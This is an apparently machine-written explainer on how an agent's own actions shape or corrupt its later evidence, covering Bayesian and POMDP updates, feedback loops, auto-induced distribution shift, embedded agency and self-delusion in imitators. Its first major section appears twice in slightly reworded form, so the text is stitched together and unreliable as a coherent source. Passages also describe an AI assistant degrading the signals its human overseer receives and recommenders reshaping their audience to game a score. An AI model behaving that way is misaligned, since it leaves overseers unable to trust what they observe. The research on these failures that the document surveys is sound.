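# How an agent's own actions change or corrupt its later evidence, and what to do about it

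## The ways an agent's actions enter its later evidence

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions based on what it observes. Examples include a doctor choosing treatments, a recommendation system, a warehouse robot, and a language model that edits files and runs commands. Many agents also learn, using earlier observations to make better choices later. But their actions partly determine what they observe, so they can end up with data that support a false belief, or without data they need.

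A doctor sees how patients respond to the treatments she prescribes, but not how the same patients would have responded to others. Her decisions therefore shape her data and affect whether she can compare the treatments at all. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) contrasts her situation with classical statistical learning, where the learner is given a finished dataset and has no control over how it was collected. Statisticians can often ignore the problem because they work in that second setting.

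### The loop of action, observation and belief

Suppose that time runs in steps. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, the sequence of its actions and observations so far: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on up to aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁. Its policy, π, is the rule that takes the history and returns the next action, aₜ. The action changes the world, the world returns an observation oₜ, and the pair joins the history. The observation comes from a probability distribution:

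oₜ ~ P( · | hₜ, aₜ)

The vertical bar means "given". The doctor's actions must appear to the right of the bar because her later evidence depends on them, and this dependence causes all the difficulties of her position. An astronomer timing the pulses of a distant star could remove every action from the right-hand side without losing anything.

In Bayesian updating, an agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each. After an observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A hypothesis that made the observation impossible gets probability zero. How likely an observation is under a hypothesis depends on the action taken, so a correct update needs a correct record of both the action and the observation.

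Usually the agent cannot see the full state of the world, a condition known as partial observability. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the example of a robot in an office building, to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Their model has a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The robot keeps a belief state b, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each step:

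b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the action has probably taken the robot. The factor in front adjusts that prediction using what the robot then saw, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to one.

The same paper applies the formula to a robot in a row of four squares. The robot can recognise the goal, which is the third square from the left, but the other three squares look identical. Each move, east or west, succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The robot starts by assigning a probability of one third to each non-goal square. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities become 0.10 for the leftmost square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the rightmost. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability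 for the rightmost square rises to 0.74.

The robot has learned a good deal from an observation that never changed, but only because it remembered which way it had moved. If it had recorded its first move as "west", the same formula and observation would have given the leftmost square a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. That one wrong entry would have moved most of its belief to the wrong end of the row, even though every sensor worked.

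Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes has learned that it was in a dead end. But an agent sometimes has to choose between the action that looks best now and one that would teach it more. Taking a worse-looking action for what it may reveal is called exploration. Regret is the usual measure of how well a learner handles this choice. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes it as a comparison between the learner's reward and that of the best option.

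A doctor has two treatments, one that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 50%. She tries each once and from then on prescribes whichever has the better average. One time in five (0.4 × 0.5), the better treatment fails its only trial while the worse one succeeds. Her estimate for the better treatment is then zero, and although her records contain no error, it stays at zero because no further patient receives that treatment. Over the next 1,000 patients, she can expect about 500 cures where the better treatment would have given 600, a regret of 100 cures.

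A policy in regular use also affects which situations the agent meets and how often, a mix called the policy's induced distribution. A driver who keeps a long gap to the car ahead, for example, meets many cars cutting in and few emergency stops. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this mix can change even when the environment does not. A learner estimates the value of its actions from its experience, uses those estimates to choose a new policy, and then has different experiences under that policy. They do not count this as a change in the environment, and anyone diagnosing a failure should also distinguish the two.

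Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data. Even if the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, a model that does very well on the old inputs can do poorly on the new ones.

### Self-confirming and self-blinding loops

The feedback from action to evidence can do harm in two different ways. One is a self-confirming loop, in which acting on a belief produces data that agree with it whether or not it is true. Suppose a gardener believes that a certain plant will die without daily water, waters it every day, and sees it thrive. The plant would also have thrived if it needed water only once a week. The gardener has plenty of accurate data, but another year of daily watering would not show whether the belief is true. To find out, the gardener would have to skip a few days.

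In a self-blinding loop, an agent's actions remove or degrade information that it would later need. A diver who kicks too hard inside a sunken wreck stirs up the silt and soon cannot see the way out. The diver may hold no false beliefs, but looking harder does not help once the silt is in the water. The diver has to avoid stirring it up in the first place, which is why cave diving courses teach kicks that leave the bottom undisturbed.

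So anyone checking an agent for self-confirmation should ask what the agent has never tried, even when its data look excellent. A check for self-blinding must happen before the action or use a source of information that the action could not affect.

### Auto-induced distribution shift

Auto-induced distribution shift is the general term for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A media outlet causes this kind of shift when its inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. This is covariate shift, because the readership has changed. If the stories also change what a given reader wants to read, the relation between input and answer changes too, which is called concept shift. As a contrast, the paper describes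 a crash-prediction model that was trained on summer data and is then used in snow. Its inputs have also shifted, but the model did not cause the snow.

Such a shift is not a fault in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake in response and avoid the collision, so the forecast turns out false. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, designers want an agent's progress to change its inputs. As a walking robot improves, it spends less time on the floor, so its early experience of falling over stops being typical.

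A shift can be welcome or unwelcome, depending on the goal, and the score may not show which kind has occurred. A recommendation system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience until the audience is easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard changing the audience as a form of cheating in cases such as news recommendation, and their experiments tested which training methods cause it.

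Two later papers name problems closely related to auto-induced distribution shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses "endogenous distribution shift" for cases where designers set a controller's safety margin from past interactions with other agents, but those agents react to the new controller, so the past interactions no longer describe their behavior. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses "endogenous non-stationarity" for cases where deploying a policy provokes strategic responses that change the rewards or the dynamics of the world. It adds that stronger policies may cause larger shifts. Both terms are narrower than auto-induced distribution shift, which also covers cases where the world does not respond strategically.

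### Five places where an action can enter

The symptoms and repairs depend on where in the loop the agent's action enters. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) traces automated decisions about people, such as lending and hiring, from the person, through the measured features and the model, to the decision. It classifies feedback into five loops, according to which part of that path the decision feeds back into. The division below follows the agent's evidence from the world to its memory, so it includes damage to sensors and records. The symptoms listed are rules of thumb.

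| Where the action enters | Example | First symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases get sampled | A lender sees repayment records only for the applicants it approved | Counts for some options or groups stop growing while measured accuracy stays high |
| The outcome being predicted | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default likelier | Forecasts fare better or worse where someone acts on them than where nobody does |
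| The situations reached | A self-steering car drifts towards the verge, a view absent from its training drives | Good scores on recorded data, then errors in live use that follow one upon another |
| The sensor or channel | A helicopter's downwash raises dust that hides the landing ground | Readings turn noisy or flat just after the agent's own actions |
| The stored record or memory | A clean-up script deletes the log that listed what it deleted | Entries are missing, or disagree with an independent count |

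Selective sampling is hard to notice from the inside because the remaining data look normal. Pagan and colleagues describe speech-recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers give up, so the company's new data come from native speakers, and the next model may favour native speakers even more. The people who left are the ones who would have complained, so the data contain no complaints. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) describes a similar problem in software that sends police where earlier patrols discovered crime. Patrols discover crime where they go, so the software can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. According to the paper, including crimes reported by residents, which come from outside the loop, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it unless someone also changes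 how the system takes in its data.

The lender's interest rate affects the outcome itself. Pagan and colleagues note that this creates a feedback loop only if the altered outcome is used again, for instance when the lender retrains the model on it. Without such reuse, the model has still made some borrowers worse off, but it has not yet corrupted its own evidence. Research on performative prediction covers models that change the outcomes they predict.

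A car that learned to drive by imitation can drift onto the verge through its own small mistakes, which puts it in a situation its training did not cover, even though the road and the rules of driving have not changed. A test on recorded drives will miss this problem because a competent driver made the recordings. DAgger, a training method for agents that learn by imitation, was developed to address it.

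An action on a sensor degrades the evidence about a situation without changing the situation itself. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely for an AI assistant and the human it serves. The assistant interferes when it takes one action although another would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, and would have given the human a strictly more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if scrambling the first can produce the second, but not the reverse. The paper also proves that a human who knows the assistant's policy, or at least has well-calibrated expectations about it, can still form calibrated beliefs, so that things to which she gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Interference then makes her less certain but not systematically wrong.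 This guarantee does not cover someone who takes a degraded reading at face value.

One action can enter at several of these places together. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* describes such a case.

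## The ways an agent's actions enter its later evidence

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions based on what it observes. Doctors choosing treatments, recommendation systems, warehouse robots, and language models that edit files and run commands are all agents. Many agents also learn from earlier observations to make better choices later. But an agent's actions partly determine what it observes later, so it can end up with data that support a false belief, or without data it needs.

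A doctor sees how patients respond to the treatments she prescribes, but not how the same patients would have responded to others. Her decisions therefore determine what data she gets and affect whether she can compare the treatments. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, contrast her situation with classical statistical learning, where the learner is given a finished dataset and has no control over how it was produced. Statisticians often work in that classical setting, where they can ignore this problem.

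### The loop of action, observation and belief

Suppose that time runs in steps. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, the sequence of its actions and observations so far: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on up to aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁. Its policy, π, is the rule that takes the history and returns the next action, aₜ. The action changes the world, the world returns an observation oₜ, and the pair joins the history. The observation comes from a probability distribution:

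oₜ ~ P( · | hₜ, aₜ)

The vertical bar means "given". For an astronomer timing the pulses of a distant star, we could delete every action from the right-hand side and lose nothing, because the astronomer's actions don't affect the pulses. We can't do this for the doctor, whose difficulties arise because her actions affect what she later observes.

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each. After an observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. A hypothesis that made the observation impossible gets probability zero. How likely the observation was also depends on the agent's action, so a correct update needs a correct record of both the action and the observation.

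Usually the agent cannot see the full state of the world, a condition that researchers call partial observability. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the example of a robot in an office building, to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Their model has a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The robot keeps a belief state b, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each step:

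b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the action probably took the robot. The factor in front weights that prediction by how well it fits what the robot then saw, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to one.

The same paper illustrates the formula with a robot in a row of four squares, where the third from the left is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look identical. Each move, east or west, succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At the start, the robot assigns a probability of one third to each square other than the goal. After it tries to move east and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10 for the leftmost square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the rightmost. After a second attempt to move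 east, again without seeing the goal, the probability for the rightmost square rises to 0.74.

The robot learned a lot from an observation that never changed, but only because it remembered which way it had moved. If its record of the first move had read "west", the same formula and observation would have given a probability of 0.90 for the leftmost square and 0.05 for each of the other two. That one wrong entry about its own behaviour would have moved most of its belief to the wrong end of the row, even though every sensor worked.

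Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. A robot that drives forward and crashes, for example, learns that it was in a dead end. Still, an agent sometimes has to choose between the action that looks best now and one that looks worse but may teach it more. Choosing the second is called exploration. The usual measure of how well a learner handles this choice is regret, which *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes as comparing the learner's reward with that of the best option.

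A doctor has two treatments, one that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 50%. She tries each once and from then on prescribes whichever has the better average. One time in five (0.4 × 0.5), the better treatment fails its only trial while the worse one succeeds. Her estimate for the better treatment is then zero, even though her records are accurate, and it stays at zero because no later patient receives that treatment. Over the next 1,000 patients, she can expect about 500 cures instead of the 600 expected from the better treatment, a regret of 100.

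A policy in regular use also affects which situations the agent meets and how often. This mix of situations is called the policy's induced distribution. For example, a driver who keeps a long gap to the car ahead meets many cars cutting in and few emergency stops. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out that this mix can change while the environment stays the same. A learner estimates the value of its actions from its experience, adopts a new policy based on those estimates, and then has different experiences. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a change in the environment, and someone looking for the cause of a failure should also distinguish the two.

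Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data. Even if the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, a model that is very good on the old inputs can be poor on the new ones.

### Self-confirming and self-blinding loops

In a self-confirming loop, acting on a belief produces data that fit the belief whether or not it is true. A gardener believes that a certain plant will die without water every day, waters it every day, and watches it thrive. The plant would also thrive on this schedule if it needed water only once a week. The gardener has plenty of accurate data, but another year of daily watering would not show whether the belief is true, whereas skipping a few days would.

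In a self-blinding loop, an agent's actions remove or degrade information it would later need. For example, a diver who kicks too hard inside a sunken wreck stirs up silt and soon cannot see the way out. The diver may have no false beliefs, but looking harder doesn't help once the silt is in the water. Divers have to prevent the problem, which is why cave diving courses teach kicks that don't disturb the bottom.

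A person checking an agent for self-confirmation should ask what the agent has never tried, even when its data look excellent. A check for self-blinding has to happen before the action or rely on information that the action could not affect.

### Auto-induced distribution shift

Auto-induced distribution shift is the general name for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike introduced the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They contrast this with a crash-prediction model that learned from summer data and is then used in snow, a change the model did not cause. A media outlet causes a shift in its own inputs when its inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. This is covariate shift, because the readership has changed. If the stories also change what a given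 reader wants to read, the relation between input and answer changes too, which statisticians call concept shift.

Such a shift is not a fault in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the warning works, drivers brake and avoid the collision, which makes the forecast false. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, designers want the shift. As a walking robot improves, it falls less often, so its early experience of falling stops being typical. Any learner whose progress affects what it encounters will see its inputs change as it improves.

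Whether a shift in an agent's later evidence is welcome depends on the goal, and the measured score may not show whether the shift was welcome. A recommendation system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience to be more predictable. Krueger and colleagues consider changing the audience a form of cheating in cases such as news recommendation, and they tested experimentally which training methods cause it.

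Later papers have named narrower forms of auto-induced distribution shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses "endogenous distribution shift" for a case where designers set a controller's safety margin from past interactions with other agents. Those agents then react to the new controller, so the old interactions no longer describe them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses "endogenous non-stationarity" for cases where deploying a policy provokes strategic responses that change the rewards or the dynamics of the world, and adds that stronger policies may cause larger shifts. Auto-induced distribution shift also covers changes in a world that does not respond strategically.

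### Five places where an action can enter

The signs of trouble and the repairs depend on where in the loop the agent's action enters. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies these entry points for automated decisions about people, such as lending and hiring. It follows the path from the person, through the measured features and the model, to the decision, and identifies five loops according to the part that the decision feeds back into. The division below instead follows the agent's evidence from the world to its memory, so it can include damage to sensors and records. The symptoms given are rules of thumb.

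| Where the action enters | Example | First symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases get sampled | A lender sees repayment records only for the applicants it approved | Counts for some options or groups stop growing while measured accuracy stays high |
| The outcome being predicted | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default likelier | Forecasts fare better or worse where someone acts on them than where nobody does |
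| The situations reached | A self-steering car drifts towards the verge, a view absent from its training drives | Good scores on recorded data, then errors in live use that follow one upon another |
| The sensor or channel | A helicopter's downwash raises dust that hides the landing ground | Readings turn noisy or flat just after the agent's own actions |
| The stored record or memory | A clean-up script deletes the log that listed what it deleted | Entries are missing, or disagree with an independent count |

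Selective sampling is hard for an agent to notice because the data it still receives look normal. Pagan and colleagues describe speech-recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers give up, so their complaints are lost and the new data come from native speakers. The next model may then favour native speakers even more. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study software that sends police where earlier patrols discovered crime. Patrols discover crime where they go, so the software can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Ensign and Friedler find that adding crimes reported by residents, which come from outside this loop, weakens the effect but does not remove it unless someone also changes what the system takes in.

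The lender's interest rate affects the outcome itself. Pagan and colleagues add that this creates a feedback loop only if the altered outcome is used again, for instance when the lender retrains the model on it. Without that step, the model has still made some borrowers worse off, but it has not yet corrupted its own evidence. Research on performative prediction covers models that change the outcomes they predict.

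A car that learned to drive by imitation can drift onto the verge through its own small mistakes. The road and the rules of driving have not changed, but the car is now in a situation its training did not cover. A test on recorded drives will miss the problem because a competent driver made the recordings. DAgger, a training method for imitation learning, addresses this problem.

An action can degrade a sensor's readings without changing the situation being measured. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of interference for an AI assistant and the human it serves. The assistant interferes when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a strictly more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if scrambling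 it could produce the other, but not the reverse. The paper also proves that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, so that things to which she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Interference then makes her less certain but not systematically wrong, though someone who takes a degraded reading at face value may be.

One action can enter the evidence at several of these places at once. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) describes an agent that runs a computer network and applies a newly retrieved runbook, a written procedure for operators. This changes the network's configuration, which shifts its telemetry, the stream of measurements it produces. When quality later drops, separate detectors may raise alarms about several things at once, but none of them can trace the cascade to its origin.

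### Why textbook models hide damage to sensors and memory

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), explain the blind spot with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can directly alter his thinking. Emmy lives in the world she acts on. She is made of the same material as everything around her, she is smaller than the world, and no clear boundary separates her inputs and outputs from the rest of it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded".

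Much of the theory of rational agents assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent invented by Marcus Hutter that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI also keeps a perfect memory of its whole history, so the model cannot represent an agent deleting its own log.

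The robot model of Kaelbling and colleagues can represent an action's effects on sensors, but not its direct effects on memory. The observation function depends on the action and the resulting state, so a modeller who thinks of the dust can include it in the state. But none of the distribution-shift studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected and mapped tested a change in the observation mechanism. The belief state is inside the agent and is not part of the world state, so actions in the model can change it only through the update formula.

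Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, removed that protection and asked what an agent could still know. In their model, the agent's memory at each step is whatever the environment last wrote there. The agent can prove that its history is false if the record contains an action that its policy would not have taken. But a false history can also contain only actions that the policy would have taken. They construct an environment that lets the agent run for a number of steps, cuts off half of the new entries, alters the last remaining observation, and repeats. The number of alterations grows in proportion to the time elapsed, yet every entry the agent finds is consistent with its policy, and unlimited computing power does not help it detect them.

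An agent with a trustworthy clock could detect the cuts, because its history would have fewer entries than there had been steps. But Orseau and Ring argue, less formally, that an environment could also fool a reward-seeking agent with forged histories of the right length, because the agent's behaviour can become predictable. An agent that always acts to learn more would be harder to fool, since its actions stay unpredictable. The truncation result matters more in practice, because real logs are seldom forged this way, but an ordinary program that trims old entries can unintentionally produce the same effect as truncation by the environment.

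There is no agreed replacement for the dualistic picture. In a companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring went further and let the environment compute the agent. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this version is a useful theory, because it assumes so little. They examined a smaller change, in which AIXI predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn even an environment that only repeats each action back to it. Whether it would also fail when it chooses its own actions is an open question.

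Embedding also weakens the earlier account of belief. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete and accurate model of that world, so the truth may not be among the hypotheses it updates. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this by modeling the agent as a small automaton that runs inside the environment and whose internal state limits its capacity.

Traces left in the environment can also help an agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the environment can act as a learning agent's external memory and replace some of its internal resources. The agents in those experiments did not deliberately leave themselves notes. This makes such systems harder to maintain, because an agent may rely on traces that nobody has listed as part of its memory and that routine cleanup would remove.

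## Separating what an agent did from what it observed

An agent that learns from its history has to treat its actions differently from its observations. Observations are evidence about the world, but the agent's own actions usually are not, because it chose them using only what it already knew. When a neighbour who reads the forecast every morning leaves home with an umbrella, other people can infer that rain is likely. Someone who picks up an umbrella without checking the forecast learns nothing about the weather by doing so.

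The people on the street are conditioning, which means updating on a value as evidence about its causes. The person who picked up an umbrella without checking was intervening, which means setting the value oneself. A value set this way is no evidence about its causes. Statisticians write do(a) for an action a that the agent set itself. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show how an agent forms false beliefs, which they call self-delusions, when it conditions on its own actions. Their main example is a model that learned to predict an expert and now has to act in the expert's place.

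### The prize and the frog

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many records of the expert, each listing the box opened and its contents. The records don't show how the expert knew. The hidden location of the prize is denoted θ.

The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is there:

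P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in it, and the 0 is the probability that they would open it if the prize were in box 2.

When the model plays, it cannot see the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, the formula again gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in the chosen box, before the box is opened. The same would have happened with box 2, but a random pick finds a frog half the time.

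The error is in the factor for the action. The expert's choice depended on θ, but the model's did not. The model had a probability of ½ of picking box 1 wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) ÷ (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

If the model then opens box 1 and finds a frog, the corrected update makes it certain that the prize is in box 2. The uncorrected update gives both hypotheses a probability of zero, because the expert never opens the box with the frog, so the formula divides zero by zero.

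### The rule for a sequence of actions

Suppose that θ stays fixed while the agent acts many times. An agent that conditions on everything multiplies the prior probability of each θ by two kinds of factor, one for each action and one for each observation:

P(θ | a₁…aₜ, o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(θ) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | θ, earlier history) × Πᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ, earlier history)

An agent that treats its own actions as interventions leaves out the action factors:

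P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(θ) × Πᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ, earlier history)

The actions still appear to the right of the bar, because the agent needs them to interpret what it saw. The robot in the row of four squares updated its beliefs this way, with no factor for how likely it was to move east. Ortega and colleagues explain that engineers in control and reinforcement learning normally get this right without trying, because they treat the agent as outside the probability model. The danger arises when one model predicts both actions and observations.

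To choose its next action, the imitator needs the probability that the expert would take each action, averaged over the possible values of θ:

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) = Σ_θ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ, history) × P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ)

The sum can be hard to compute, but the agent can easily draw an action with the right probabilities. It draws one value of θ at random from its current beliefs, then does what the expert would do if that value were true. This method, called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933, and textbooks often present it as a useful heuristic. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the aim of imitating the expert, once the agent stops treating its own actions as evidence.

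Thompson sampling also explores without a separate instruction to explore. A doctor who thinks there is a 10% chance that the second treatment is better prescribes it to about one patient in ten, and those patients' results raise or lower that probability. Under broad conditions, the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two updates on a five-armed bandit, which is like a row of five slot machines with unknown odds. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little erratic, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator does not know which arm is best. These figures determine how its belief that arm 3 is best changes if it happens to pull that arm first:

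| Stage | Probability that arm 3 is best, conditioning on the pull | The same, treating the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing arm 3, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| If the arm then pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| If the arm does not pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

If the agent conditions on its own choices, it rates arm 3 higher after a losing pull than it did at the start. The effect compounds with repeated pulls. Four typical pulls of a bad arm produce one win and three losses. Those results alone would cut the odds in favour of that arm over any one other arm to a ninth of their starting value. But counting each choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by six, or by 1,296 over four pulls, so they end up at 144 times their starting value.

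In the published comparison, each method had three runs of 20 rounds, and arm 1 was the best arm. One conditioning run chose arm 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. Another chose arm 2 in 14 rounds, and the third settled on arm 1. The three intervention runs switched between arms for longer, but all of them chose arm 1 in at least four of the last five rounds. Six short runs are only an illustration, though the arithmetic gives good reason to expect the same pattern in more runs.

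### When the correction matters and what it requires

The problem disappears if the agent can see the hidden factor. A model that observes where the prize is before choosing will open the right box. Its choice then adds no information about θ, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Observations are often rich enough to have nearly the same effect. Suppose a model learns to drive from someone who brakes for pedestrians. If its camera shows the road clearly, its own braking adds no information. In fog, a model that brakes by chance may infer from its braking that someone is ahead. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to cause few problems in many practical domains, with the largest errors where the observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect more.

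Where the correction does matter, it requires knowledge of the causal structure, which the data may not reveal. Suppose a stagehand waits until the expert points at a box and then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same as before, with each box opened half the time and a prize every time. But now choosing box 1 causes the prize to be there, so a player who chooses it should be certain of finding the prize. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the prize was placed before or after the choice. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) shows that feedback can continue to fit a false causal model while an agent acts on it, so the agent may not discover the error.

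More data of the same kind does not help either. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, for a conference in May 2027) proves this for agents that coordinate several tools or services. In one of its examples, an agent has often seen a payment update followed by a shipment and predicts this sequence accurately. But the agent may still be wrong about what happens when it makes the payment update itself, perhaps because a clerk who had checked the stock used to do both. Even the best possible predictor fitted to the observed sequences keeps an error that depends on the strength of the hidden cause. This error can grow, shrink or cancel out as it passes from one component to the next.

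Song and Cai's remedy is to record what each component does after the agent acts on another one, and to keep a causal link when the expected response follows. They also calculate how many trials this takes. If there are ten real links, the action succeeds half the time, and the system detects the response 80% of the time, then 14 trials per link give at least a 95% chance of finding all ten. This guarantee doesn't cover false links, which need a separate check. In their experiments with language-model agents, adding causal structure helped most in tool-use tasks with clear dependencies between steps.

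A builder can also train the correction into a model. In a method that Ortega and colleagues propose, the trainer picks a value of θ and shows it to an expert but not to the learner. At each step, the learner predicts the expert's action and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals what it would have done in the learner's position, and the trainer scores the prediction against that. Only the learner's action takes effect and enters the history. Since the learner never saw θ, its past actions contain no information about θ beyond what its observations already gave, and it is trained to infer nothing more from them. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching because the expert's action is never carried out.

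Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the live expert. When the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to another recording that starts with the learner's action, but that recording may come from a case where the hidden factor θ was different. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of events has this problem. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded imitation from recordings alone as an open problem that would need assumptions about the hidden factor. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) assumes that the factor stays fixed throughout each demonstration, so an imitator may be able to infer it from how the world has responded so far.

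### Agents made from predictive models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token joins the context from which the model predicts the next. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text does not state, so the model is in the same position as the imitator with the boxes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. If a person had written that statement, it would be good evidence, so the model may go on to write as if it were true.

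In principle, a model that distinguishes the tokens it wrote from those it observed has many more possible contexts to learn. Ortega and colleagues point out that a symbol the model wrote should count as different from the same symbol written by a user. With two possible symbols, a context three symbols long has 8 possible forms if you ignore who wrote each symbol and 64 if you don't. In a conversation, nobody knows in advance which party will write what, so a model would have to learn every token in both versions.

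Douglas and colleagues study agents that take whatever action a model predicts a successful agent would take. They identify two failures that occur even when the model predicts perfectly. One is the self-delusion already described. If a model learns from a stock trader with private information, every purchase and sale in its data leads to a profit. The model then predicts a profit from any trade the agent makes, but without the trader's information the agent would lose half the time.

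They call the other failure predictor-policy incoherence. It concerns the agent's future actions, whereas self-delusion concerns hidden facts about the past. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. One eighth of all games start with a diamond and win, and one quarter start with a heart and win, so only a third of the winning games start with a diamond.

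An agent that copies the winners will therefore start with a diamond only a third of the time, even though that is the better move. After a first diamond, the agent would always win, because every winner in the data who started that way played two more. But the probabilities for its first move come from players who usually failed to play those two, so the agent chooses that move as if a worse player were going to take over.

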